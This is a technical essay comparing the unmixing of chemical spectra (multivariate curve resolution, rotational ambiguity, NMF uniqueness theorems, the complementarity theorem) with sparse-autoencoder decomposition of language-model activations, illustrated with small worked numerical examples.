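# Decomposing neural network activations with known reference components: lessons from the unmixing of chemical spectra

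## What does splitting an activation into parts have in common with analysing a chemical mixture?

Chemometrics uses statistics to extract chemical information from measurements. One of its oldest problems is to work out from a mixture's spectrum which substances the mixture contains and how much of each. The spectrum is a list of numbers that records how strongly the mixture absorbs light at each of several hundred wavelengths. Researchers who study neural networks face a problem with the same algebra. They record an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, at one point inside a language model and want to learn which concepts contribute to it and how strongly. In both fields, analysts sometimes know a few of the components beforehand and want to use that knowledge to help find the rest.

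### The mixture as a weighted sum

By the Lambert-Beer law, the absorbance of a dissolved substance at a given wavelength is proportional to its concentration, and the absorbances of substances in the same solution add up. The spectrum of a mixture is therefore a weighted sum of pure spectra, with the concentrations as weights. *Bin Latent Transformer (BiLT)* (2026), a paper on separating the spectra of cloudy samples, notes that Raman scattering, in which molecules shift the wavelength of the light they scatter, is similarly linear.

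Suppose one unit of dye A absorbs 2, 2 and 1 at three wavelengths, and one unit of dye B absorbs 1, 2 and 3. A mixture of two units of A and one unit of B absorbs 5, 6 and 5. Both dyes contribute to every reading, so a chemist cannot assign any single reading to either dye.

For a whole set of samples, Tauler (2001), in *Calculation of maximum and minimum band boundaries of feasible solutions*, writes the model as

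D = CSᵀ + E

Each row of D is one measured spectrum, and each column is one wavelength. C has a row for each sample and a column for each component, and its entries are the amounts. Each row of Sᵀ is the pure spectrum of one component. (The T marks a transpose, so S holds the pure spectra as columns.) The residual E has the same shape as D and equals D − CSᵀ. For the two dyes, D is the single row (5, 6, 5), C is (2, 1), Sᵀ stacks the two pure spectra, and E is zero. Such a model is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in C when S is fixed and linear in S when C is fixed.

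Chemists use the term multivariate curve resolution for the task of recovering C and S from D. Tauler divides it into finding the number of components, finding C, and finding S. Without further information, infinitely many pairs of C and S fit D equally well. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity. Remote-sensing researchers do the same task when they separate the light from a patch of ground into contributions from soil, water and vegetation, and they call it unmixing.

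### Activations and the directions in them

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. An activation is that vector at one layer and one token position. Single neurons, the coordinates of this vector, often respond to several concepts that have no evident connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this as the reason researchers largely stopped assuming that each neuron stands for one thing.

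The next candidate is a direction, a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation. The strength of a concept is the amount of that vector in the activation. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the idea with the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates at the last word predicts whether the subject is plural, that sum is a probe for grammatical number. If adding a vector to the activation makes "are" more likely relative to "is", that vector steers towards the plural. Arditi and colleagues, whose experiments Levine describes, found one direction in several public chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting the same direction turns refusal on or off.

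Results of this kind support the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every concept has a direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions. In its weak form, this holds only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and list counterexamples to the strong one, including features spread across several interacting subspaces. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a growing consensus that directions are candidate units, but argues that isolated directions miss more complex structure.

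Some of the addition is literal. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. But those addends are the outputs of parts of the network. That the total also splits into concepts is a further assumption, and the one that a decomposition rests on. (The residual stream has nothing to do with the residual E. The first is the activation, the second what a fit fails to explain.)

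A model also seems to distinguish far more concepts than its activations have coordinates. The superposition hypothesis is that it stores them along directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Levine draws five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two neighbours are both present at strength 1, a reading along either one gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. A space of thousands of dimensions fits far more directions, with much less interference between them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

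A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to write activations as sums of this kind. Call the activation h. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry of the result and, in the standard design, sets every negative entry to zero. This yields a list c of coefficients, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction of its own and adds up the products. With the directions as the columns of S, and leaving out a constant offset that many SAEs include,

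h = Sc + e

where e is the residual. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the average of

‖h − Sc‖² + λ‖c‖₁

small. The first term is the squared length of the residual. The second is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the number λ sets how heavily they count. Stack many activations as the rows of D and their coefficient lists as the rows of C, and the result is D = CSᵀ + E again.

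The set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. It usually has several times as many directions as the activation has coordinates, which makes it overcomplete. Barez and colleagues give factors from 2 to 16, depending on the layer. Very few directions are active at once. A common variant keeps only the k largest coefficients, with k typically between 32 and 150.

SAE developers typically hold every direction at unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the directions to compensate, without making any more coefficients zero. Tauler similarly recommends fixing the length of the pure spectra where nothing else sets their scale, because doubling a spectrum and halving its concentrations leaves D unchanged.

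| Place in the model | Chemical mixture | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row of D | Spectrum of one sample | Activation at one token |
| Column of D | Wavelength | Coordinate of the activation |
| Row of Sᵀ | Pure spectrum | Feature direction |
| Entry of C | Concentration | Coefficient |
| Missing from S, so partly in E | Unknown impurity | Unmodelled feature |

The table pairs things that hold the same position in an equation, but the two things in a pair don't always behave alike. For example, a chemist can often buy a pure substance and measure it alone, but nobody can do that with a component such as refusal.

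### How much the analyst knows beforehand

If the analyst knows every pure spectrum, only C is missing, and regression can find the amounts that bring CSᵀ closest to D, usually with no negative amounts allowed. In some techniques the analyst can look up the components. *SparseEB-gMCR* (2025) describes this for mass spectrometry, where the patterns have so few peaks that they match well against recorded libraries. For activations, least squares alone does not give a unique answer when the known dictionary is overcomplete, because the same vector can be written in many ways. Levine points to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list of coefficients from fewer measurements than there are coefficients. It gives conditions under which the sparse answer is unique when the dictionary is known.

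If the analyst knows none of the components, both C and S are missing and the problem is blind factorisation. The usual chemical algorithms, as *EB-gMCR* (2025) describes them, update C and S in turn under constraints such as non-negativity until the product reproduces the data. Many methods for activations belong to the same family and differ in what they forbid. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) lines several of them up:

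- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be perpendicular and of unit length.
- K-means clustering assigns each sample to exactly one component.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both factors.
- Semi-NMF forbids them only in the coefficients.

An SAE is also a blind method, with sparsity as its main constraint. Levine asks whether the network uses the directions an SAE finds, or whether they are a new coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe.

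Between the two lies partial supervision, in which the analyst knows some components and must estimate the others. Write S₁ for the known directions and S₂ for the unknown ones, with the coefficients C₁ and C₂ to match:

D = C₁S₁ᵀ + C₂S₂ᵀ + E

Chemists often know only some of the components in a mixture. *SparseEB-gMCR* mentions patterns that are not in any library, and Tauler shows how to add a known spectrum to the fit as an equality constraint, which forces the estimated profile to equal the recorded one at every wavelength. For activations, researchers have methods for finding known concepts and methods for discovering new features, but they mostly use them separately. Supervised methods such as probes find the direction of a concept from labelled examples. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering that concept, but they cannot discover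 a feature that nobody thought to label. SAEs can discover features but do not start from the directions that researchers already trust.

Two dyes are enough to show the difficulties of partial supervision. Suppose the chemist knows the spectrum of A but doesn't know about B, and fits the mixture (5, 6, 5) with A alone. The least-squares fit gives 3 units of A, although the sample contains 2. B's spectrum overlaps with A's, and the fit counts the overlap as extra A, as in Levine's reading of 1.31. The residual is (−1, 0, 2). No amount of A removes it, so the fit must be missing something. But the residual is not B's spectrum, which is (1, 2, 3), and it can't be the spectrum of any dye, because no dye has a negative absorbance. To recover B's spectrum, the chemist must add exactly one unit of A back to the residual, and the fit doesn't provide that number.

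Knowing only some of the components leaves two questions. The first is uniqueness, or how far the known components, the data and any justified constraints together determine the unknown components. The second is what the residual contains if the analyst fits only the known components, and how much of the unknown components' signal has already been included in the known coefficients. The second question may matter more to someone auditing a language model with a handful of trusted directions, because a feature outside that set can inflate the reading for a familiar direction instead of showing up as an anomaly.

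### Where the two fields have met

Spectroscopists have used autoencoders for years. *EndNet* (2017) introduced a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for unmixing hyperspectral images, which record a full spectrum at every pixel. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the early papers to train SAEs on language-model activations, came six years later. *AGSA-Net* (2026) classifies satellite and aerial images with the help of an unmixing autoencoder whose component amounts are non-negative and sum to one at each pixel.

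The clearest chemical example comes from Georgiev, Fernández-Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperspectral unmixing for Raman spectroscopy via physics-constrained autoencoders*. Their encoder turns a spectrum into proportions, and their decoder holds the pure spectra. They tested the design on 240 mixtures of glucose, sucrose, fructose and maltose of known composition, taking 1,920 spectra with five-second exposures and 7,680 noisier ones with half-second exposures. When they added spectra of the pure sugars to the data, conventional methods did about as well as the autoencoders on the clean measurements. Without the pure spectra, the autoencoders did substantially better at both noise levels. They note that a user can also fix parts of the decoder to known spectra, which makes the network partially supervised. Their benchmarks, however, test the blind version, in which no spectra are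 fixed.

The autoencoder of Georgiev and colleagues resembles an SAE partly because they share a name. Theirs compresses a spectrum of many wavelengths into a few proportions, whereas an SAE usually expands an activation into a longer list of numbers and relies on sparsity to keep the list readable. Their success on sugars is therefore weak evidence about how well SAEs work on language models.

Interpretability researchers took their tools mainly from sparse coding. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to neuroscientists who proposed that the brain represents information through sparse combinations of basic signals, and to signal-processing researchers who learned overcomplete dictionaries from data. Interpretability researchers have also used PCA and NMF, but according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), these are no longer the predominant methods for language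 models.

Semi-NMF is the closest equivalent to curve resolution for activations. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the neurons of a language model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token's vector separately. The coefficients must be non-negative, like concentrations, but the directions can have entries of either sign because the activations do. Barez and colleagues report that semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

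Archetypal analysis, which builds each component as a weighted average of actual data points, has also been applied to both spectra and activations. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (2025) cites its uses in hyperspectral unmixing as well as *Archetypal SAE* (2025), which imposes the same restriction on the dictionaries of SAEs for vision models and reports that repeated training runs then agree better. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes that the restriction causes this agreement, attributing it to the choice of metric and to the initialisation, which gives runs with the same candidate points identical starting dictionaries.

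Searches of preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that applies multivariate curve resolution to the activations of a language model, though they could have missed equivalent work under another name. The closest match in wording, *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025), analyses a Fourier spectrum over patterns of active neurons, not a mixture of pure components. *From Latent Variables to Large Language Models* (2026), published in Spectroscopy, translates 51 terms between AI and chemometrics. It pairs the autoencoder with PCA but has no entry for SAEs or for decomposing activations. Outside chemistry, *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (2026), a paper on monitoring wear, cites the chemists' theorems on partly known factors.

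A theorem about D = CSᵀ + E holds whether the rows of D are spectra or transformer activations, as long as the data satisfy its premises. Chemists have good physical reasons to assume, for example, that concentrations are non-negative. Each premise needs separate evidence for activations, and until that evidence exists, applying a uniqueness result from spectra to activations is an inference.

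## Why can the same mixtures be split in many ways, and what does non-negativity rule out?

The rotational ambiguity of the model D = CSᵀ + E follows from one line of algebra. Take any invertible square matrix T with one row and one column for each component. Because T⁻¹T is the identity matrix,

CSᵀ = C(T⁻¹T)Sᵀ = (CT⁻¹)(TSᵀ)

The factors CT⁻¹ and TSᵀ therefore leave the same residual as C and Sᵀ, so they fit the data equally well. Each row of TSᵀ is a weighted sum of the old spectra, and each column of CT⁻¹ is a weighted sum of the old concentration profiles, each of which lists the amount of one component in every sample. The same algebra applies to activations, where T mixes feature directions.

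de Juan, Jaumot and Tauler, in *Multivariate Curve Resolution (MCR). Solving the mixture analysis problem*, a tutorial for chemists, distinguish three kinds of ambiguity. Permutation ambiguity means that the components have no natural order. Intensity ambiguity is the free choice of scale, which disappears once the length of the spectra is fixed. Rotational ambiguity arises when T blends different components and so changes the shapes of the profiles. (The name is loose, because T does not have to be a rotation.) Only rotational ambiguity can lead a chemist to the wrong substance.

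### Three mixtures with a range of answers

Suppose a chemist measures three mixtures of two substances at three wavelengths. The pure spectra are s₁ = (2, 1, 0) and s₂ = (1, 1, 1). Each mixture contains one unit of the first substance, and the three contain zero, one and two units of the second, respectively. The concentration profiles are therefore c₁ = (1, 1, 1) and c₂ = (0, 1, 2), and the rows of D are (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2).

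The chemist sees only D. Now pick a number t, add t copies of s₁ to s₂, and subtract t copies of c₂ from c₁:

(c₁ − tc₂)s₁ᵀ + c₂(s₂ + ts₁)ᵀ = c₁s₁ᵀ + c₂s₂ᵀ = D

The terms in t cancel, so the data stay the same. In matrix form, T has the rows (1, 0) and (t, 1). Without constraints, t can be any number.

Non-negativity limits t on both sides. The new second spectrum is (1 + 2t, 1 + t, 1), and its first entry is negative when t is below −1/2. The new profile of the first substance is (1, 1 − t, 1 − 2t), and its last entry is negative when t is above 1/2. Every value of t from −1/2 to 1/2 is feasible.

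| t | Second spectrum | Amounts of the first substance | Second substance's share of the total signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/2 | (0, 0.5, 1) | 1, 1.5, 2 | 25% |
| 0 (the truth) | (1, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 1 | 50% |
| 1/2 | (2, 1.5, 1) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 75% |

All three rows of the table reproduce D exactly, but across the mixtures the amount of the first substance doubles in one row, stays constant in another, and drops to zero in the last.

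Non-negativity rules out blending s₂ into s₁. Adding u copies of s₂ to s₁ gives (2 + u, 1 + u, u), whose last entry is negative if u is negative. The matching change turns c₂ into (−u, 1 − u, 2 − u), whose first entry is negative if u is positive. So u must be 0, and s₁ and c₂ each have only one possible shape, while s₂ and c₁ can vary.

The first substance's spectrum is therefore fully determined, but its amount in the third mixture could be anything from 0 to 2. Measuring s₁ separately and fixing it in the fit would still not determine t.

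### Searching for T

In practice chemists have no valid pair of factors to start from, so they use singular value decomposition (SVD) to get a substitute. SVD writes D as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the columns of V, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how much each pair of vectors contributes. Keeping only the r largest singular values gives the best least-squares approximation to D with r components.

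For the three mixtures the singular values are 6.87, 0.87 and 0, so there are two components. The two columns of V that matter are v₁ = (0.78, 0.54, 0.31) and v₂ = (−0.47, 0.19, 0.86). The second has a negative entry and cannot be an absorbance spectrum. Chemists call such vectors abstract factors, because they reproduce the data without describing any substance. The real spectra are combinations of them:

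s₁ = 2.11v₁ − 0.75v₂
s₂ = 1.63v₁ + 0.58v₂

These four weights form a matrix T with Sᵀ = TVᵀ and C = UΣT⁻¹. We can therefore recover the components by finding T, which has far fewer entries than C and S. In *Handling experimental data in FACPACK*, Sawall, Kubis and colleagues analyse 208 infrared spectra of a reacting rhodium compound, each with 1,453 readings. For three components, this means finding the nine entries of T instead of the 4,983 entries of C and S.

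Reducing the problem with SVD leaves it just as ambiguous, because SVD determines the plane (or higher-dimensional space) that contains the pure spectra but not their positions within it.

### How alternating least squares picks one answer

The most widely used program for the task is probably MCR-ALS (multivariate curve resolution by alternating least squares). Tauler, Kowalski and Fleming built an early version to monitor an industrial process and described it in *Multivariate Curve Resolution Applied to Spectral Data from Multiple Runs* (1993). De Juan and colleagues describe the procedure in their tutorial as follows.

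1. Choose the number of components, usually from the singular values. If two numbers give equally plausible results, take the smaller unless chemical knowledge favours the larger.
2. Guess the spectra or the concentration profiles. One method picks the most dissimilar spectra in the data. Another, evolving factor analysis, tracks how the singular values grow during a reaction and estimates when each component appears and disappears.
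3. Hold the spectra fixed and compute the amounts by least squares, C = D(Sᵀ)⁺, where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse of a matrix that is not square. Then impose the constraints, for example by replacing negative amounts with zero.
4. Hold the amounts fixed, compute the spectra as Sᵀ = C⁺D, and impose the constraints on them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the lack of fit barely changes. The lack of fit is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by the sum of squared data.

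Besides non-negativity, a chemist may require that each profile has a single peak, that the concentrations add up to a known total, or that a component is absent from certain samples. De Juan and colleagues applied the method to a Raman image of an emulsion, with 3,600 pixels and 253 channels. They fitted four components and stopped once the lack of fit changed by less than 0.1%, with a final lack of fit of 7.8%. The components were still somewhat ambiguous under non-negativity alone, but adding constraints on which components were absent from which regions made the solution unique.

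A good fit alone would not have revealed the ambiguity, because every feasible pair fits equally well. Suppose the algorithm starts from the two most dissimilar of the three mixtures, (2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 2). Least squares then gives the amounts (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). None is negative and the residual is zero, so the algorithm stops where it began, at t = 1/2. If it starts from (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) instead, it stops at t = −1/2. The algorithm stays at any feasible pair it starts from, so the chemist's result depends on the starting guess.

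Different programs also give different results from the same data. In *Comparative multivariate curve resolution study in the area of feasible solutions*, Schröder, Sawall and colleagues simulated a reaction in which X turns reversibly into Y and Y turns into Z. They analysed the spectra with several programs, three of which also fitted a kinetic model, which describes the reaction's speed. These three reproduced the data with relative errors below 0.002%, but their estimates of the first step's rate constant were 5.31, 3.60 and 4.34, when the true value was 4. The estimates differed even though a kinetic model is a much stronger constraint than non-negativity.

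In infrared data from a real catalytic reaction, estimates of the first step's rate constant ranged from 32 to 371, while estimates of the last step's ranged only from 4.28 to 4.66. The first constant was far more uncertain than the last, although both came from the same fits, and a chemist who ran only one program would not have seen this difference.

### Mapping the other answers

Lawton and Sylvestre (1971) developed the first well-known method for finding all the feasible answers for mixtures of two components. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) credits them with the term self-modelling curve resolution. Later methods either look for the extremes of the feasible set or try to draw all of it.

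Tauler's method starts from one feasible solution, such as the output of MCR-ALS, and varies T under the chosen constraints to find the solutions in which each component contributes the least and the most to the total signal. The profiles at these two extremes mark the edges of a feasible band. In the three mixtures, the readings add up to 18 and the second component contributes 9 + 9t of that total, so its smallest and largest shares are the 25% and 75% in the table.

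The width of this range shows how serious the ambiguity is. De Juan and colleagues measured it for a mixture of two known substances and an unknown one, using a chromatogram, a series of spectra recorded while the mixture separates. Even when they required non-negative profiles and a single peak per substance over time, the largest and smallest possible contributions differed by 0.22 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the component. They consider an ambiguous solution satisfactory if the components of interest have little or no ambiguity, however ambiguous the others are.

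*Evaluation of the extension of rotation ambiguity associated to multivariate curve resolution* (Zhang, Zhang and Tauler, 2019) compares the two extremes with the area of feasible solutions, which represents every feasible spectrum or profile as a point. The extremes give a simpler estimate and can be calculated for any number of components and any type of constraint, but they do not describe everything between them.

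Chemists construct the area of feasible solutions by rescaling each spectrum so that its weight on the first singular vector is 1, then using the other r − 1 weights as coordinates. A point belongs to the area if some invertible T containing those weights makes both factors non-negative. The area lies on a line for two components and in a plane for three.

If every spectrum is rescaled to add up to 1, it has the form (2/3 − x, 1/3, x), so the single number x identifies it. The mixtures lie at x = 0, 1/6 and 2/9, and spectra without negative entries lie between 0 and 2/3. Each mixture is now a weighted average of the two pure spectra, so it must lie between them. One pure spectrum must therefore be at 0, because a mixture lies there and a lower x would make an entry negative. The other can lie anywhere from 2/9 to 2/3, and the true s₂ is at 1/3. Since the first spectrum is fixed, changing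 both at once gives no further solutions.

The same picture holds for more components. The mixtures span an inner polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the non-negative spectra that SVD allows form an outer polytope around it. The pure spectra are the corners of a simplex, which is a segment for two components, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Every simplex that contains the inner polytope and stays within the outer one is a feasible answer. Gillis and Rajkó explain that finding an exact non-negative factorisation is equivalent to finding such a simplex when the number of components equals the rank of the data, which is the number of independent spectra in it. Chemists have algorithms that draw the whole feasible set for up to four components, and they can sample it for larger numbers.

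Suppose noise makes the instrument record −0.01 instead of 0 for the first mixture at the third wavelength. Non-negative amounts and spectra cannot reproduce a negative reading, so under strict rules the feasible set is empty. Sawall and colleagues found an empty set for the rhodium data, even though the measurements had little noise.

Their remedy is to accept entries slightly below zero, up to a fixed fraction of the profile's peak. When they added noise of 1.5% to simulated data and allowed deviations of about 2.5%, the bands were close to those for noise-free data. In both of their experimental data sets, however, the statistical estimate of the tolerance was too small, and they had to multiply it by four. If the tolerance is too small, the method finds nothing, and if it is too large, non-negativity no longer rules much out.

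A systematic error did more damage than noise. One of the data sets had a slightly wrong baseline, the signal that the instrument records when nothing absorbs. Non-negative solutions existed, but they made no chemical sense. The plausible solution had broad negative regions in two of its spectra, so the non-negativity constraint excluded it from the feasible set. Sawall and colleagues had to correct the baseline a second time.

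### When non-negativity leaves only one answer

Gillis and Rajkó give an example with four mixtures, three components and four wavelengths. The pure spectra are (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their proportions in the mixtures are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/4, 3/4) and (0, 3/4, 1/4), so no mixture is pure. In suitable coordinates, the outer polytope is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The mixtures lie at (1/2, 0), (0, 1/2), (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4), and the pure spectra must form a triangle that contains them.

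Only one triangle works, so the factorisation is unique up to order and scale. To contain the mixture on the bottom edge of the square, a triangle must have either a corner at that point or a side along that edge. The same applies to the mixture on the left edge. A triangle with a corner at either mixture cannot contain the remaining points. The triangle must therefore have sides along both edges, which puts one corner at (0, 0). Its other corners must be at (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the last two mixtures would fall outside.

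One necessary condition for a profile to be unique can be checked without solving the geometry. The profile's support, meaning the positions where it is not zero, must not contain the support of another profile in the same factor. If one spectrum is positive wherever a second is, one can subtract a small multiple of the second from the first without producing a negative entry, then increase the amounts of the second component to keep the mixtures unchanged.

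In the three mixtures, the two profiles that vary are s₂, which is positive wherever s₁ is, and c₁, which is positive wherever c₂ is. With two components, the factorisation is unique if, within each factor, neither profile's support (the set of positions where it is positive) contains the other's. With three or more components, the same condition on every pair of profiles is still necessary but not sufficient.

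Separability of both factors is sufficient for a unique factorisation, but it is a much more demanding condition, and Gillis and Rajkó note that most data sets do not meet it. The amounts are separable if, for every component, some sample contains only that component. The spectra are separable if every component has a wavelength at which only it absorbs.

If only one factor is separable, the split may not be unique. Suppose each component has a wavelength where only it gives a signal, but no mixture is pure. Any other feasible spectrum must then be a blend of the pure spectra with non-negative weights, because a negative weight would produce a negative reading at that component's own wavelength. Many such blends may fit the data. Neymeyr, Kubis and colleagues prove in *Why is the Peak Group Analysis so effective for IR spectra analysis?* that the pure spectrum is the shortest vector among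 all blends with the same height at its own wavelength. An algorithm that looks for the shortest vector therefore finds the pure spectrum, but the preference for short vectors is an assumption beyond non-negativity.

The sufficiently scattered condition relaxes separability. Treat the r amounts in each sample as a point, and form the cone of all non-negative combinations of these points. The condition requires this cone to contain every vector x that satisfies

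x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖

These vectors form a round cone that touches every face of the non-negative region. A second requirement rules out borderline cases in which a rotated copy of the non-negative region also contains all the points.

*On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos, 2017) illustrates the sufficiently scattered condition for three components with a triangle and a circle inside it that touches all three sides. Sufficiently scattered data only need to surround the circle, while separable data have a point at each corner of the triangle. With two components, the cone that the circle represents fills the whole non-negative region, so the two conditions are the same.

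If both the amounts and the spectra are sufficiently scattered, the non-negative factorisation is unique. This requires each component to be absent from at least r − 1 samples. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with the square, the second component is absent from only one of the four mixtures, so the condition fails, but the factorisation is still unique.

The test is also hard to run. *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software* (Gillis and Luce, 2024) shows that it amounts to finding the longest vector in a polytope, where a search can stop at one corner even though another is farther out. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The paper's software took a few seconds on average with ten or fewer components. It can handle up to a few dozen, which is far fewer than an SAE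 dictionary contains.

Random data satisfy the condition easily if there are enough samples. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) reports that random matrices almost always pass when each component has at least r − 1 zeros, and illustrates this with 500 samples. In one experiment, Gillis and Luce generated only five samples per component, and many of the matrices failed even when very sparse. Both experiments placed the zeros at random. Components that tend to occur together would leave parts of the cone empty, so these success rates may not hold for real data.

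Many spectra have few zeros or none, which makes a condition on both factors impractical. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing, among all factorisations in which the amounts are non-negative and each profile adds up to 1, the one with the smallest determinant of SᵀS, which measures the volume that the spectra span. This recovers both factors if the amounts are sufficiently scattered and the spectra are linearly independent, even when the spectra have negative entries.

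That case is closer to semi-NMF for activations, in which only the coefficients must be non-negative. With two or more components, this constraint alone never gives a unique answer. Adding the first component's coefficients to the second's keeps both non-negative, and subtracting the second direction from the first leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In the three mixtures, allowing negative entries in the spectra removes the lower limit on t.

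The determinant criterion selects an answer whether or not the data meet its condition. For the three mixtures, it picks t = 1/2 and treats the third mixture as a pure substance, because nothing in the data shows that this mixture still contains the first substance. The condition of Fu and colleagues is also sufficient but not necessary. For factorisations with one non-negative factor, *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) derives the first criterion that is both necessary and sufficient.

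### When some profiles are unique and others are not

Mathematicians have mostly asked whether a whole factorisation is unique. Chemists often care about one substance, and they distinguish four grades:

- Full uniqueness: every spectrum and every concentration profile is unique.
- Partial uniqueness: at least one component, but not all of them, has both a unique spectrum and a unique concentration profile.
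- Fractional uniqueness: a component has one unique profile, either its spectrum or its concentrations, while the other profiles need not be unique.
- Non-uniqueness: no profile is unique.

In the three mixtures, the first substance's spectrum and the second substance's relative amounts are unique, but the first's amounts and the second's spectrum are uncertain. This is a case of fractional uniqueness. For activations, the equivalent of the first substance would be a feature whose direction is certain but whose coefficients are not.

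Gillis and Rajkó prove a theorem that can certify a single profile. Chemists had published an informal version, the restricted data-based uniqueness theorem. It assumes an exact non-negative factorisation with as many components as the rank of the data. A component's spectrum is then unique if two conditions hold:

- Some sample contains only that component.
- At the wavelengths where the component does not absorb, the spectra of the other r − 1 components are linearly independent.

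The proof considers any alternative factorisation. To reproduce the pure sample, the alternative can use only components whose spectra are zero at every wavelength where that sample is zero. By the second condition, the data at those wavelengths still have rank r − 1, so at least r − 1 of the alternative's components must be non-zero at one or more of them. That leaves a single component to reproduce the pure sample, so its spectrum must have the same shape as the sample's.

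In the three mixtures, the theorem applies to s₁ because the first mixture is pure and s₂ is nonzero at the third wavelength, where s₁ is zero. With the roles of samples and wavelengths exchanged, it also applies to c₂.

The informal version is weaker, requiring only one wavelength at which the component is zero and all the other components are positive. Gillis and Rajkó give a counterexample with three pure samples, (2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2). The first spectrum meets the weaker requirement at the fourth wavelength. But the spectra (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) reproduce the same data, and the first two add up to (2, 1, 1, 0), so what looked like one pure substance could be a mixture of two. Small changes to the original factors cannot reveal this, because every factorisation close to the original still contains (2, 1, 1, 0).

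A certificate of uniqueness also depends on which matrix the analyst factorises. Gillis and Rajkó tested their theorem on 9,394 documents with a vocabulary of 19,528 words, where topics take the place of substances. They computed decompositions with 1 to 100 topics and certified every one as unique. But the matrix of word counts has a rank of at least 800, so 100 topics cannot reproduce it exactly. The certificates therefore apply to the approximations that the algorithm produced, and do not show that a different approximation of similar quality would contain the same topics.

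## How much ambiguity do known reference spectra remove?

If a chemist knows every pure spectrum, and no spectrum is a weighted sum of the others, least squares gives exactly one set of amounts for each mixture. For example, if s₁ = (2, 1, 0) and s₂ = (1, 1, 1), the mixture (4, 3, 2) can only be one unit of the first substance and two of the second. The chemist can work this out without assuming that the amounts are non-negative.

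When some spectra are missing, the known spectra still help, but surprisingly, they restrict the amounts of the unknown components more tightly than those of the known components.

### What known spectra reveal about an unknown component

Sawall, Fischer and colleagues proved the main result, which they call the complementarity theorem, in *Reduction of the rotational ambiguity of curve resolution techniques under partial knowledge* (2012). The theorem uses the matrix T that turns the abstract factors from SVD into physically meaningful ones, with Sᵀ = TVᵀ and C = UΣT⁻¹. Suppose there are r components and the chemist knows the spectra of m of them.

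1. Each known spectrum fixes one row of T. The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so VᵀV = I, and multiplying Sᵀ = TVᵀ by V gives T = SᵀV. Row i of T is therefore sᵢᵀV, which the chemist can calculate.
2. Because TT⁻¹ = I, row i of T times column j of T⁻¹ is zero whenever i and j differ. The column of T⁻¹ that belongs to an unknown component must therefore be perpendicular to all m known rows.
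3. T is invertible, so its rows are linearly independent. The vectors perpendicular to m of them form a space with r − m dimensions.
4. Multiplying this space by UΣ gives another space with r − m dimensions, which must contain the concentration profile of every unknown component.

If only one spectrum is missing, the space is a line, and the profile of the last component is unique up to scale.

*Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* reaches the same result without SVD, by removing the known directions from the data. One way to do this is to choose a list of weights q, one per wavelength, that makes the weighted sum of every known spectrum zero. Only the unknown components then contribute to Dq. For the three mixtures (2, 1, 0), (3, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 2), with s₁ known, the weights (0, 0, 1) give (0, 1, 2), and the weights (1, −2, 0) give (0, −1, −2). Both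 are the second substance's profile, c₂ = (0, 1, 2), up to scale.

The missing spectrum is still undetermined. In this example, s₂ could have the shape (0, 0.5, 1) or (2, 1.5, 1). The chemist learns how the amount of the unknown substance varies from mixture to mixture, but not its spectrum. Similarly, for activations with a single missing feature, we would know how strongly the feature is active on each token but not its direction.

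The theorem also holds with the two factors exchanged. If the chemist knows all but one of the concentration profiles, the spectrum of the remaining component is unique up to scale.

### Counting the freedom that remains

T has r² entries. Fixing the scale of each component removes r of them and leaves r(r − 1) free numbers. Each known spectrum removes another r − 1, so m known spectra leave (r − m)(r − 1). For ten components, seven known spectra reduce the count from 90 to 27.

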